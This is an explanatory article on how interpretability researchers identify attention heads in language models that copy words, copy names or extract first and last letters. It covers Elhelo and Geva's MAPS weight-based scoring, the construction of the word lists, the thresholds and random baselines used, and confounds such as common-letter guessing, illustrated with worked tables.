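# Attention heads that copy words, copy names and extract letters: how they are found and how far the claims hold

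## What an attention head computes, and what it means for one to implement a relation

Attention heads are components of the transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. A head reads from some positions in a text and writes a vector at another position. A model contains hundreds or thousands of heads, which learn their functions during training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, have found heads that seem to do one simple thing. Some raise the probability of a word that already appears in the text, and some do this only for names. Others raise the probability of a given word's first or last letter.

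Researchers often claim that an attention head does a particular job, and for most jobs it takes human judgment to decide whether the claim holds. If the job is repeating a word or finding its first letter, a few lines of code are enough. Elhelo and Geva (2024) built on this in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, which introduced MAPS, a method that scores every head in a model for such jobs using only the model's weights.

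### From text to prediction

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, a fragment or a punctuation mark. GPT-2's vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens and Llama-3.1's has roughly 130,000. The space before a word is usually part of the token, so the same word can be split differently depending on whether a space precedes it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) give the example of "Ralph", which is one token after a space and two tokens ("R" and "alph") without one. The model receives only each token's index number, which doesn't show that "bend" starts with b, so a model that can spell must have learned this in training.

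The embedding matrix E has one row per token, a vector of d numbers, and the model starts at each position with the row for the token there. Each layer then reads the vector and adds something to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix U converts the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which are the model's probabilities for the next token.

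Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can take the vector that a single head added, multiply it by U, and see which tokens the head pushed up or down. Layer normalization, a rescaling step, makes this slightly inexact. Sharkey, Chughtai, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this captures only the head's direct effect. It doesn't show how the head may change what later layers do.

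### Where a head reads and what it writes

Heads in the same layer run side by side and add their outputs separately. The usual description gives each head four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and output. Elhage and colleagues observed that these only ever act in pairs, queries with keys and values with output, so two combined matrices are enough: the QK matrix and the OV matrix. Take a text of n positions, let the residual-stream vectors form the rows of X, and let H be the number of heads per layer. Leaving out bias terms, as Elhelo and Geva do, a head computes

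$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{X\,W_{QK}\,X^{T}}{\sqrt{d/H}}\right)$$

$$Y = A\,X\,W_{OV}$$

The head uses the QK matrix to score the vector at each position against the vectors at that position and all earlier ones. The square root only keeps these scores in a range where the softmax behaves well. The softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and row i of A holds the weights for position i. Multiplying A by X gives, for each position, a weighted average of the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The OV matrix, which some papers write W_VO, transforms these averages into the output Y, which the head adds to the stream.

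Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two halves separately with a thought experiment. Run the model once and record every head's attention shares, then run it again with those shares frozen. In a model made only of attention layers, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, and the OV matrices do all the remaining work of the heads. It is then natural to translate an OV matrix into tokens, by multiplying it with the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other:

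$$M = E\,W_{OV}\,U$$

M has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion entries. The entry in row "bend", column "b" is how strongly the head would push the output toward "b" if it attended fully to "bend" and nothing had been added to that token's embedding. The table is too large to read in full, but researchers can look up individual entries.

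### One head in one sentence

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien, Conmy and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small predicts it. Their account includes head 9 in layer 9, and a table in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists the heads by number.

At the last token, "to", this head's QK matrix compares the vector there with the vectors at earlier positions. Heads in earlier layers have added information to the vector at "to" that lowers the scores of both Johns, so most of the attention goes to "Mary". To use invented figures, "Mary" might get 0.8, each "John" 0.05, and the other words the remaining 0.1 between them. The head sums the vectors at these positions, weighted by these figures, and passes the sum through its OV matrix. Multiplying the head's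 output by U gives "Mary" one of the highest scores. The head adds its output to the stream at "to", where it combines with the outputs of all the other components.

The OV matrix copies whichever name the head attends to. If the head had attended to "John", the same matrix would have raised the score for "John", even though that is the wrong answer. The QK matrix and the heads that feed it determine which of the two names is copied. Wang and colleagues call this kind of head a name-mover head.

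### A relation is a list of pairs

Elhelo and Geva make phrases like "name in, same name out" precise by defining a relation as a set of pairs, each with a source token and a target token. Examples are (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo) for country to capital, (bend, b) for word to first letter, and (table, table) for plain copying. A head implements a relation more strongly if, given the source, it strongly promotes the target for more of the pairs. The same pairs can be used to describe a suppression head, which demotes the target.

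Copying is hard to define precisely. Elhage and colleagues tried to say what makes a matrix a copying matrix and found several reasonable definitions, none of them clearly the right one. One could require only that a token raise its own logit, or that it raise its own logit more than any other. Elhage and colleagues also mention heads in somewhat larger models that carry over a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which is a kind of copying. Defining a relation by a list of pairs and a cut-off settles such questions by stipulation, but it leaves out some functions. A head that always attends to the preceding token has a clear function, but that function lies in its QK matrix, and no list of pairs can express it. Elhelo and Geva acknowledge this limitation for positional features and idioms.

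### Encoding, performing, mattering

The claim that a head "implements word to first letter" could mean three things. It could mean that the weights encode the relation. In that case, the row of M for "bend" has "b" near the top, the row for "table" has "t", and so on. It could also mean that the head performs the relation on a given text, so that when the model reads a sentence containing "bend", the vector the head writes raises the score of "b". Or it could mean that the model depends on the head and gets first letters wrong without it. Papers often conflate these claims. Elhelo and Geva rightly test them separately, because each can be true when the others are false.

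A head can encode a relation without performing it. Attention shares must add up to one, so a head must attend somewhere even when it has nothing useful to fetch. In trained models, much of that attention goes to the first token of the text. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) cites a measurement of almost 80% for Llama-3 405B. Researchers commonly interpret this as a resting state. A census of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), supports that interpretation. In the layers tested, spreading this attention evenly over the last 64 positions did more damage than switching the head off. So a head's weights might correctly encode the first letter of every word while the head stays in this resting state for nearly every sentence.

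A head can also write a word's first letter without its own weights mapping words to letters. Deep in the network, the vector at "bend" contains much more than the embedding of "bend". If an earlier layer has already added "b" to that vector, a head that only copies the vector's contents will write "b".

Whether a head implements a relation is a separate question from how much the model depends on it. In Wang and colleagues' account, backup heads take over when the name movers are knocked out, so removing a head that was copying the name may barely change the answer. The heads that steer attention away from "John" matter a good deal to the answer, even though they don't write "Mary" themselves.

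### Two ways to intervene

Ablation tests whether a model needs a head for a given task. The researcher replaces the head's output with zeros, or with its average over some dataset, and measures how much worse the model does at the task. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, find the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning to the rest of the network. Either replacement can push the network into states it never reaches in normal use, in which case part of the damage comes from the unusual state rather than the loss of the head. Ablation also doesn't show why the model needed the head. For example, a model should complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Removing a component might spoil the answer because the component carried the landmark, or because it carried the fact that the text is in English.

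Activation patching narrows this down by replacing the component's output with its output on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda's example pairs the Colosseum prompt with "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the head's output, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt with the saved output in place of the head's own. If the answer shifts from "Rome" toward "Paris", the head carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Both prompts are in English and both ask for a place, so neither of those facts can explain the shift. Patching therefore tests whether a component carries information that differs between the two prompts.

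Putting a vector from an altered prompt into the normal run tests whether the original vector was necessary for the answer, while putting the normal vector into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. When two heads can stand in for each other, disrupting either one changes nothing but restoring either one works, so the pair looks unimportant in the first test and decisive in the second. The choice of prompts matters just as much. With John and Mary, replacing the names shows where the model holds them, while making a third person, Alice, the subject of the last clause shows what depends on a name being repeated. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that results also vary with methodological details.

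### When a name explains something

Researchers name heads after functions, using terms such as "name-mover head", "previous-token head" and "induction head" (one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of whatever followed it). Sharkey and colleagues argue that such a description is a hypothesis, and that the field has commonly treated it as a conclusion. The description explains the head, rather than only recording what someone saw it do, if it predicts behaviour in new cases. For example, a "first-letter head" should raise the score of "p" for "pond" even if nobody used "pond" to find the head, and should do so in sentences unlike those used to find it.

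Existing labels for attention heads have a mixed record. Wang and colleagues labelled four heads in GPT-2 small as induction heads, but *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) re-examined them with new scores and kept the label for only two. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which assigns roles mainly from attention statistics, the labels agreed across fresh draws of inputs for 77–87% of heads, and the rest changed with the sample. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that heads in the tiny model Pythia-14M that seemed to help with ambiguous words failed to do so in new sentence frames, though some heads in the larger Pythia-410M still helped. Labels are also sometimes misreported. Kadem and Zheng's review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), describes layer 9, head 9 of GPT-2 as suppressing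 predictions, but Wang and colleagues' circuit has it as a name mover.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that the question "What does this head do?" is too vague, and they ask researchers to state which quantity they mean to measure and under which interventions. Attention patterns, for example, show where a head reads but not what it does with the information there. For this reason, Trott (2025), who studied heads that attend to the preceding token in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, noted that this pattern is necessary but not sufficient for calling them previous-token heads.

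Even several kinds of evidence together can mislead. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, looked for heads behind clock-time arithmetic in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Removing one head hurt performance on the task, its output contained readable information about the task, and restoring that output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the ablation damage. If this head selected the operation, moving its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model favor the addition answer. The move raised that answer's log-probability by 1.21, but output from a control prompt that also asked for subtraction raised it by 1.34. The head was carrying broad context from the prompt, not selecting addition. Quirke limits this result to the heads and prompts he tested.

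### Why letters and names make a fair test

For relations such as copying a word or extracting a letter, at least the right answer is beyond dispute. The last letter of "bend" is "d", for example. Describing a component by looking at the texts that activate it most leaves more room for interpretation. Sharkey and colleagues warn that people who do this tend to project their own concepts onto the component. In one study, annotators gave the same direction inside the language model BERT very different meanings depending on which dataset the texts came from.

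Researchers can also easily score a head on thousands of words that played no part in finding it. Every relation has close rivals that a loose description would confuse with it. For example, a head that copies names may copy every word, and a head that yields first letters may yield any letter the word contains. Testing the head on lists for the rival relations tells these apart. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives practical reasons for choosing the name sentence: the answer is a single token, the template varies in controlled ways, and GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of the prompts right, which leaves failures to compare with the successes.

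Copying words, copying names and extracting letters are about the easiest functions anyone could pick, which is mostly an advantage when testing a method. Joshi and colleagues list "Is this the honesty feature?" alongside "What does this head do?" as questions that need a definite target. A method that cannot establish that a head extracts first letters is unlikely to work for honesty. Success with letters would be weaker evidence that the method works for honesty, because nobody has a list of correct pairs for honesty to score the head against.

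## Choosing the relations and building the word pairs

Elhelo and Geva scored heads on twenty relations, which they classified as algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic or translation. In four of the five algorithmic relations (copying, name copying, word to first letter and word to last letter), the answer is the source word or one of its letters.

Copying is the least demanding relation for a head because the source and target are the same token. The head needs no information about what the word means or how to spell it, so missing knowledge can't explain a failure to copy.

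Name copying applies the same rule only to names, to test whether a head copies names selectively. A higher score on names than on ordinary words is evidence that it does.

The letter relations require information about spelling, which a token's index number doesn't contain. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, found that the token's embedding contains only part of this information, and that it is especially incomplete for letters after the first. The first-letter and last-letter lists use the same source words, so if a head does well on first letters and badly on last letters, the choice of words can't explain the difference.

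### Where the pairs came from

The letter pairs are older than MAPS. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023) collected 47 relations to test whether a simple linear function could turn a model's internal vector for a subject, such as Miles Davis, into the vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". They took the factual pairs from existing datasets but compiled the linguistic lists themselves, including 241 words for each letter relation. The Bau Lab (2023) hosts both letter lists publicly with the rest of the project's data.

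Elhelo and Geva reused these words and converted the letters to lower case. For copying, they drew 500 strings at random from the 10,000 most frequent words in a list based on Google Books. They asked ChatGPT for the names. They put a space before every word, because more words are single tokens that way, and dropped any pair in which either side took more than one token. They repeated this for each tokenizer, so the lists differ in length between model families.

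| Relation | Llama-3.1 | Pythia | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 450 | 432 | 436 |
| Name copying | 134 | 113 | 132 |
| Word to first letter | 238 | 237 | 238 |
| Word to last letter | 238 | 237 | 238 |
| Country to capital | 45 | 32 | 43 |

A few pairs can matter more when a list is short. Elhelo and Geva count a pair as a hit if the target is among the tokens that the head's weights raise most for the source, and they say that a head implements a relation if it hits at least 15% of the pairs. On the Pythia lists, that takes 65 hits for copying but only 5 for capitals. A few lucky hits could therefore get a head classified as a "capital head", but would hardly change its copying score.

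### What the single-token rule does to the lists

The method requires this rule because the table M, which translates a head's weights into tokens, has one row per token. A word that takes two tokens has no row to look up. Hiraoka and Inui, writing about their own dataset, give a further reason that applies to letters. If a tokenizer splits "tokens" into "token" and "s", the model can find the last letter without having learned how words are spelled.

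Lists of single-token words contain mostly common words, because tokenizers generally give whole-word tokens to frequent strings. A head might therefore score well by copying words like "water" even if it fails on rare ones like "quokka". The simplest check is to split the list by word frequency and see whether the score falls for rarer words. A stricter check uses words that take several tokens. These can't be looked up in M, but a researcher can measure what the head writes when the model reads them in a sentence.

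Elhelo and Geva ran the stricter check with new lists. The lists for the Pythia models had 283 words for copying, 83 names and 77 words for each letter relation. They compared heads' scores from the weights with what the heads wrote, across eleven relations and three models. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation was higher than for single-token words or at most 0.05 lower. This supports the method's choice of heads, but it is weaker evidence of how well those heads do on rare words, because a correlation can stay high even if every head's performance drops by half.

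The filter also leaves each model family with its own set of words. The same problem arose before work on attention heads, with LAMA, a dataset for testing language models' factual knowledge. LAMA accepted only answers that were single tokens in the models' vocabularies, and *KAMEL*, a later dataset paper, notes that this makes models hard to compare. In the MAPS lists, Llama-3.1 has 21 more names than Pythia. If the extra names are rare and heads copy rare names less well, Llama-3.1 will score lower even if its heads copy any given name just as well as Pythia's. Scoring every model only on the words that all the tokenizers keep whole removes the problem but shortens the list.

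Starting from the vocabulary can give much longer lists. Hiraoka and Inui took every token that begins a word, has at least five letters and contains only lower-case letters. This gave them between 6,130 tokens for the model Amber (vocabulary size 32,000) and 47,833 for Gemma (256,000). Some of these tokens are fragments, such as "somew" and "immedi". Fragments are fine for a first-letter list but a poor choice for last letters, because "somew" ends in w while "somewhat" ends in t, and it isn't obvious which letter a last-letter head should raise.

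### One word, many tokens

A large vocabulary also contains many versions of the same word. Elhelo and Geva list five tokens for "water" in GPT-2's vocabulary, which differ mainly in capitalization and whether they start with a space. For Llama-3.1 they list thirteen, including the German "Wasser" and the Spanish "agua". Each token has a separate column in M, and only one is the target.

A head that copies the word "water" may therefore raise "Water" slightly more than "water", in which case the copy isn't counted. To allow for this, Elhelo and Geva accept the top 3 tokens for copying and name copying in Llama-3.1, and the top 25 for other relations. In the other models, they accept only the top token for copying and name copying, and the top 10 for other relations. The adjustment is reasonable but rough, since thirteen versions of a word can easily fill the top three places. For letters,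 the top 10 leave room for "b" and "B", with and without a space.

A more direct control is to score the heads twice, once with the exact target and once with any spelling of the same word. A head whose score rises sharply the second time copies words without preserving their form. The second score should count only spelling variants. A head that raises "agua" for "water" is translating, and counting that as copying would merge two relations that Elhelo and Geva rightly keep apart.

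### Right answers for the wrong reason

Copying has more than 400 different correct answers, while the letter relations have at most 26 each, and fewer in practice because few English words begin with x or end in j. A head that raises the same few common letters for every word will therefore score hits whatever the word is. To test for this, the targets can be shuffled so that each word has another word's letter as its target. If the score hardly changes, the head's hits did not depend on the word.

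The same caution applies to whole models. Hernandez and colleagues showed the accuracy of random guessing next to their results for each relation. Such comparisons are useful for the last-letter list, where GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, gave the correct last letter for about 28 of the 241 words, and answering "e" every time might do as well.

Words that begin and end with the same letter, such as "trust" and "window", cause a different problem. The first-letter and last-letter relations have the same answer for these words, so a head that only finds first letters also scores on the last-letter list. On a list of 238 words, 36 such words would put it past the 15% threshold. A random list of English words probably has far fewer, but even ten would add about four percentage points to last-letter scores, which are low to begin with. Leaving these words out or reporting them separately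 avoids the problem.

Some names, such as "Mark", "Grace" and "Will", are also ordinary words. Elhelo and Geva illustrate the leading space with "Don", and GPT-2's tokenizer uses the same token for the beginning of "Don't". A model learns about a token from all its uses, so a head that copies only names might fail to copy "Don", and its name score would then understate how consistently it copies names. Conversely, a list of frequent words in English books will include some names, and these may account for part of a name-copying head's general copying score.

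Capital letters are a more serious confound. The names in Elhelo and Geva's examples have capitals ("Mallory", "Walt"), while their examples for general copying don't, even for a city ("ottawa"). A head that copies any capitalised word could then score much higher on names than on ordinary words, just as a name-copying head would. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs capitalised words that aren't names of people, such as "Monday" or "Ottawa". It also helps to separate names that have a second meaning from those that don't.

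### Letters compared with capitals

Country to capital is a less clean relation than those involving letters, because some countries have more than one defensible answer. Bolivia's constitutional capital is Sucre, but its government sits in La Paz. South Africa divides the role among three cities. Kazakhstan renamed Astana as Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed the name back in 2022, so a model's training text may contain both names. Whoever builds the list has to choose one answer for each country, and a head that promotes a different one will look wrong.

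The single-token rule also excludes more pairs here. It removes Saudi Arabia and Argentina, because neither "Saudi Arabia" nor "Buenos Aires" can be one token, and leaves only 32 to 45 of nearly 200 countries. Capitals also have a version of the "trust" problem. Hernandez and colleagues have separate lists for a country's capital and its largest city, and for France or Egypt the answer is the same in both. Only countries like Australia or Turkey, where the two differ, can distinguish a head that finds capitals from one that finds largest cities.

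With facts, it's also possible that the model doesn't know the answer. When Elhelo and Geva asked the models directly, with all heads in place, accuracy was between 97% and 100% for copying. For naming the company that makes a product, it ranged from 40% in GPT-2 xl to 67% in Llama-3.1 70B. If no head maps a product to its maker, the model may never have learned the fact, and the low score is then little evidence of how it stores facts it does know.

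Letters only partly avoid this problem, because a model may still be unable to give the right one. On the same word list, GPT-J gave about 224 correct first letters but only 28 correct last letters. The prompt matters too. GPT-2 xl gave about 199 correct first letters in the tests by Hernandez and colleagues, but was right only 18% of the time in Elhelo and Geva's test on nearly the same words. Hernandez and colleagues put eight solved examples in the prompt, while Elhelo and Geva put in two, each of which spelled out a whole word. A model can therefore score low because it handles the prompt badly, rather than because it lacks information about spelling.

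Hernandez and colleagues dealt with unknown answers by keeping only the pairs that a model got right. This suits their question, which is how a model retrieves facts it has. But the remaining pairs are easier, and they differ between models. For last letters, this filter would keep about 28 words for GPT-J and about 188 for LLaMA-13B. Elhelo and Geva score the weights on all the pairs, which is better for letters because a head may encode a letter that the model fails to give.

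### A small worked example

To tell these relations apart, a researcher should choose words based on which mistakes they would reveal. The ten invented entries below are examples. The first nine should be single tokens in every model being compared, which is quick to check with the tokenizers.

| Source | Copy | First letter | Last letter | Why it is in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bread | bread | b | d | ordinary word |
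| brick | brick | b | k | shares only its first letter with the target letters of "cloud" and "bread" combined |
| cloud | cloud | c | d | shares its last letter with "bread" |
| clock | clock | c | k | shares its last letter with "brick" |
| trust | trust | t | t | same letter at both ends |
| Susan | Susan | – | – | only a name |
| Kevin | Kevin | – | – | only a name |
| Grace | Grace | – | – | a name and a word |
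| Monday | Monday | – | – | capitalised, but not a person's name |
| quokka | quokka | q | a | rare, several tokens |

The first four words combine two first letters with two last letters in every possible way, so knowing one letter of a word doesn't help to guess the other. If only the head's top token counts, a head that raises "b" for every word gets "bread" and "brick" right and scores 50% on first letters. If the targets are swapped, so that "bread" and "brick" go with "c", and "cloud" and "clock" with "b", this head still scores 50%, while a head that finds first letters falls from 100% to zero.

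If the tests count more than the top token, a head that raises every letter of the word would pass both letter tests. A list of third letters (e, i, o and o for the same four words) identifies such a head, because a first-letter head should not raise "o" for "cloud". Both letter scores exclude "trust" because it starts and ends with "t", so a hit could come from either end.

In the copying test, a head that copies everything hits all nine single-token words. A name-copying head hits "Susan" and "Kevin" and misses the five lower-case words and "Monday". A head that also hits "Monday" is probably responding to capitals or to proper nouns in general. The results list "Grace" separately because neither a hit nor a miss on it is conclusive. "Quokka" has no row in M, so it is used only in the test on running text.

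A real set needs a few hundred words per relation, and the researcher should put half of them aside before scoring any heads. A model may have a thousand heads or more, so the highest score on a given list will be partly due to luck. That head's score on the held-out half is a fairer estimate.

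## Scoring every head from its weights and checking the scores on text

Once the word lists exist, a researcher can score a head by looking up the rows of the table M for the source words and checking how high the targets rank, without using prompts or running the model. Elhelo and Geva did this for every head in six models: GPT-2 xl (the largest GPT-2), Microsoft's Phi-2, the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1. For five of the six, they report how well the scores matched the heads' outputs as the model processed short texts.

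### Turning rows into a score

For the pair (bend, b), Elhelo and Geva take the tokens with the k highest numbers in the row for "bend". If "b" is among them, the pair is a hit. The relation score is the share of pairs that are hits:

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R}\mathbb{1}\left[\,t\in \text{topk}(m_s)\,\right]$$

Here D_R is the list of pairs for the relation R, m_s is the row for the source token s, and the term after the sum is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. With 238 source words and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the calculation uses about 12 million of M's 2.5 billion entries.

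The table below gives invented scores for five source words. To keep it small, the head can raise or lower only six tokens.

| Source | b | c | d | e | p | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bend | 5.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| past | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| cloud | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.0 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| table | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.8 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| drop | −0.1 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

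With k = 2, the first and last letters of "bend" are both hits, because its two highest tokens are b and d. "Past" also gets both. For "cloud" the top two are d and b, so only the last letter is a hit. "Table" and "drop" get only their first letters. The first-letter score is 4/5, or 0.80, and the last-letter score is 3/5, or 0.60.

With k = 1, the first-letter score is still 0.80, but the last-letter score falls to 0.20, because only "cloud" has its last letter ranked first. The choice of k therefore matters most for relations that a head promotes only moderately. Elhelo and Geva kept k low, as earlier work had done, so that a hit means the head gives the target high priority. They used k = 10 for letters and k = 1 for the two copying relations, except in Llama-3.1, where they used 25 and 3 respectively.

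To score suppression, they reverse the sign of every number in the row, so that the tokens the head lowers most come first, and then count hits in the same way. In the toy example, the head lowers t most for "bend" and d most for "table". For all five words, the most lowered token is neither the word's first letter nor its last, so with k = 1 the suppression score is zero for both relations.

A score of 0.80 means that the head favours the right token for 80% of the words. The score depends only on ranks, so it doesn't measure how strongly the head favours those tokens. Dividing all of a head's weights by a hundred would leave its relation scores unchanged, although the head would then hardly affect the model's predictions.

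### The vector that the head reads

Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes every position separately. The first layer's MLP changes the embedding before heads in later layers receive it. Elhelo and Geva therefore normalise each embedding and pass it through the first MLP before multiplying by the OV matrix. They skip this step for heads in the first layer, which come before that MLP, and for all of Llama-3.1 70B, where they observed better results without it.

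Including the MLP brings M closer to the input the head receives in practice, but the score then no longer measures the head alone, since the first MLP may already have made a word's first letter easy to extract. The exception for the 70B model is less satisfactory, because better results are a weak reason to change a measurement. It also means that differences between the two Llama models may come partly from how Elhelo and Geva scored them.

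M leaves out the bias terms, which are fixed vectors that some models add to a head's calculation whatever the input. A bias term raises the same tokens for every word, so it could push a target into or out of the top k. Elhelo and Geva acknowledge this, and their measurements on text include the bias of the value matrix. Good agreement between weights and text would suggest that the omission has little effect on the scores.

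### The threshold and the random baseline

At the 15% threshold, a head in GPT-2 xl can fail on up to 202 of the 238 words and still be labelled a "first-letter head". Elhelo and Geva chose 15% after trying other thresholds and comparing trained heads with random matrices.

Chance alone would produce a score far below 15%. If the order of tokens in each row were random, a given letter would be among the top 10 of 50,000 tokens once in 5,000 rows, so a list of 238 words would usually produce no hits. Elhelo and Geva were concerned instead that the scores might reflect similarities between token embeddings rather than anything the head does. For example, if a word's embedding already resembles the column for the same word in U, a matrix that leaves its input unchanged will appear to copy.

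They tested this by scoring random matrices in place of the heads, on the same relations. For each layer, they drew as many matrices as the layer has heads, from a normal distribution with the average mean and standard deviation of that layer's OV matrices. In Phi-2, both Pythia models and both Llama-3.1 models, no random matrix reached the threshold for any relation. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of the 1,200 random matrices did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads.

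This is good evidence that the scores depend on what the heads learned. Elhelo and Geva say the same test would have justified a lower threshold, but they chose 15% so that a relation head would encode a substantial part of its list. The comparison with random matrices is imperfect, however, because a real OV matrix is the product of two narrow matrices. In GPT-2 xl, a head's output can therefore vary along only 64 of the 1,600 dimensions of the residual stream, and a random matrix of the same shape doesn't have this limit. Multiplying two narrow random matrices would have imitated an untrained head more closely.

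### A head that raises the same letters for every word

The random baseline cannot detect a head that raises letters regardless of which word it reads. In the toy table, a head that put d and t on top for every word would score 0.60 on last letters, the same as the invented head with k = 2. Real letter lists have the same problem, because ten places can hold more than a third of the alphabet, and the 25 places used for Llama-3.1 can hold every letter but one.

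Published letter counts show how well such a head could do. In *The Frequency and Versatility of Initial and Terminal Letters in English Words* (1982), Solso, Juel and Rubin counted the first and last letters of 40,181 different words from a corpus of American texts. The table gives the totals of their counts for several fixed sets of letters. These totals are not in their paper or in Elhelo and Geva's.

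| Letters raised for every word | First letters right | Last letters right |
|---|---|---|
| s | 11% | 22% |
| s, c | 21% | 24% |
| s, c, p, a, b | 41% | 27% |
| ten commonest first letters (s, c, p, a, b, d, r, m, t, f) | 67% | 52% |
| ten commonest last letters (s, e, d, y, n, g, t, r, l, a) | 47% | 89% |

A head can pass the threshold for first letters by always raising the same two letters, whatever the word, and one letter is enough for last letters. With ten letters, such a head could score 0.67 on first letters. The best first-letter heads that Elhelo and Geva found score 0.67 in Pythia 6.9B and 0.75 in Pythia 12B, so the scores alone hardly rule out that these heads ignore the word. The same is true in Llama-3.1 8B, where the best head scores 0.89, which a head could match by always raising the seventeen most common first letters.

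The last-letter scores indicate that the best first-letter heads in these models must be responding to the particular word, rather than always raising the same common letters. A head that always raised the ten most common first letters would also get the last letter right for about 52% of words, but no head scores above 0.27 on last letters in Pythia 6.9B, or above 0.16 in Pythia 12B. Solso and colleagues' words include many plurals, past tenses and forms in -ing, which are probably rarer in the MAPS lists. But even if all words ending in s, d or g are removed, the ten letters would be right for 31% of last letters. The gap is much larger in Llama-3.1 8B, where the highest last-letter score is 0.27. The seventeen letters end 80% of all the words, and 65% after the same removal.

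The evidence is weaker for heads that score closer to the threshold. The best first-letter head in GPT-2 xl scores 0.32, and a head that always raised s, c, p and a, whatever the word, would score 0.35. If the word list contained no words ending in s, those four letters would be right for only 6% of last letters, and no head in GPT-2 xl scores above 0.05 on last letters. So the comparison that rules out this explanation for the best Pythia and Llama heads cannot rule it out for the GPT-2 xl head.

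The evidence for last-letter heads is weaker still. The highest score in any of the five models with published maxima is 0.27. Among words that don't end in s, a head that always raised e would score 0.16, and one that always raised e and d would score 0.31. A head could therefore reach any of these maxima by raising the same one or two letters for every word, so a score of this size is evidence that a head extracts last letters only if it falls when the targets are shuffled.

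Elhelo and Geva's data give some reason to worry about this. For every head in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, they counted how many different tokens rank first in the output when each token in the vocabulary is used as the source. The number generally falls from early to late layers, apart from a slight rise near the end. They suggest that later heads map a large set of inputs to a small set of outputs. A first-letter head fits that description, but so does a head that raises the same few letters whatever the input.

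### How many heads reach the threshold

The table gives the number of heads that reach 15% for each relation, with suppression heads in brackets.

| Model | Copying | Name copying | First letter | Last letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 35 (8) | 71 (23) | 4 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Phi-2 | 15 (7) | 25 (9) | 5 (2) | 1 (0) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11 (5) | 27 (9) | 13 (2) | 2 (2) |
| Pythia 12B | 9 (7) | 23 (7) | 13 (0) | 1 (2) |
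| Llama-3.1 8B | 2 (0) | 3 (3) | 15 (9) | 2 (1) |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1 (2) | 14 (8) | 19 (11) | 2 (3) |

The counts don't show how far above the threshold the heads score. The next table gives the highest score of any head in each model, again with suppression in brackets. Elhelo and Geva don't list these maxima for Phi-2.

| Model | Copying | Name copying | First letter | Last letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
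| GPT-2 xl | 0.52 (0.29) | 0.92 (0.97) | 0.32 (0.04) | 0.05 (0.06) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.53 (0.41) | 0.96 (0.96) | 0.67 (0.31) | 0.27 (0.24) |
| Pythia 12B | 0.42 (0.31) | 0.65 (1.00) | 0.75 (0.11) | 0.16 (0.19) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.18 (0.11) | 0.71 (0.72) | 0.89 (0.61) | 0.27 (0.25) |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.22 (0.18) | 0.83 (0.66) | 0.95 (0.56) | 0.16 (0.33) |

In the first table, the number of copying heads falls from 35 of 1,200 heads in GPT-2 xl to one of 5,120 in Llama-3.1 70B. Model size alone may not explain the drop, because in the Llama models more versions of each word also compete for the top places. The two Pythia models use the same tokenizer and the same k, and their count only falls from 11 to 9 as the model nearly doubles in size.

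By contrast, the number of first-letter heads rises from 4 in GPT-2 xl to 19 in Llama-3.1 70B. Their share of all heads is almost the same in these two models, at 0.3% and 0.4%, and is larger in Pythia 6.9B, at 1.3%. The best score rises steadily, from 0.32 to 0.95. Part of that rise may come from the more lenient k = 25 in the Llama models, but k was the same for GPT-2 xl and the Pythia models, and the best score still rises from 0.32 in GPT-2 xl to 0.67 and 0.75 in the Pythia models.

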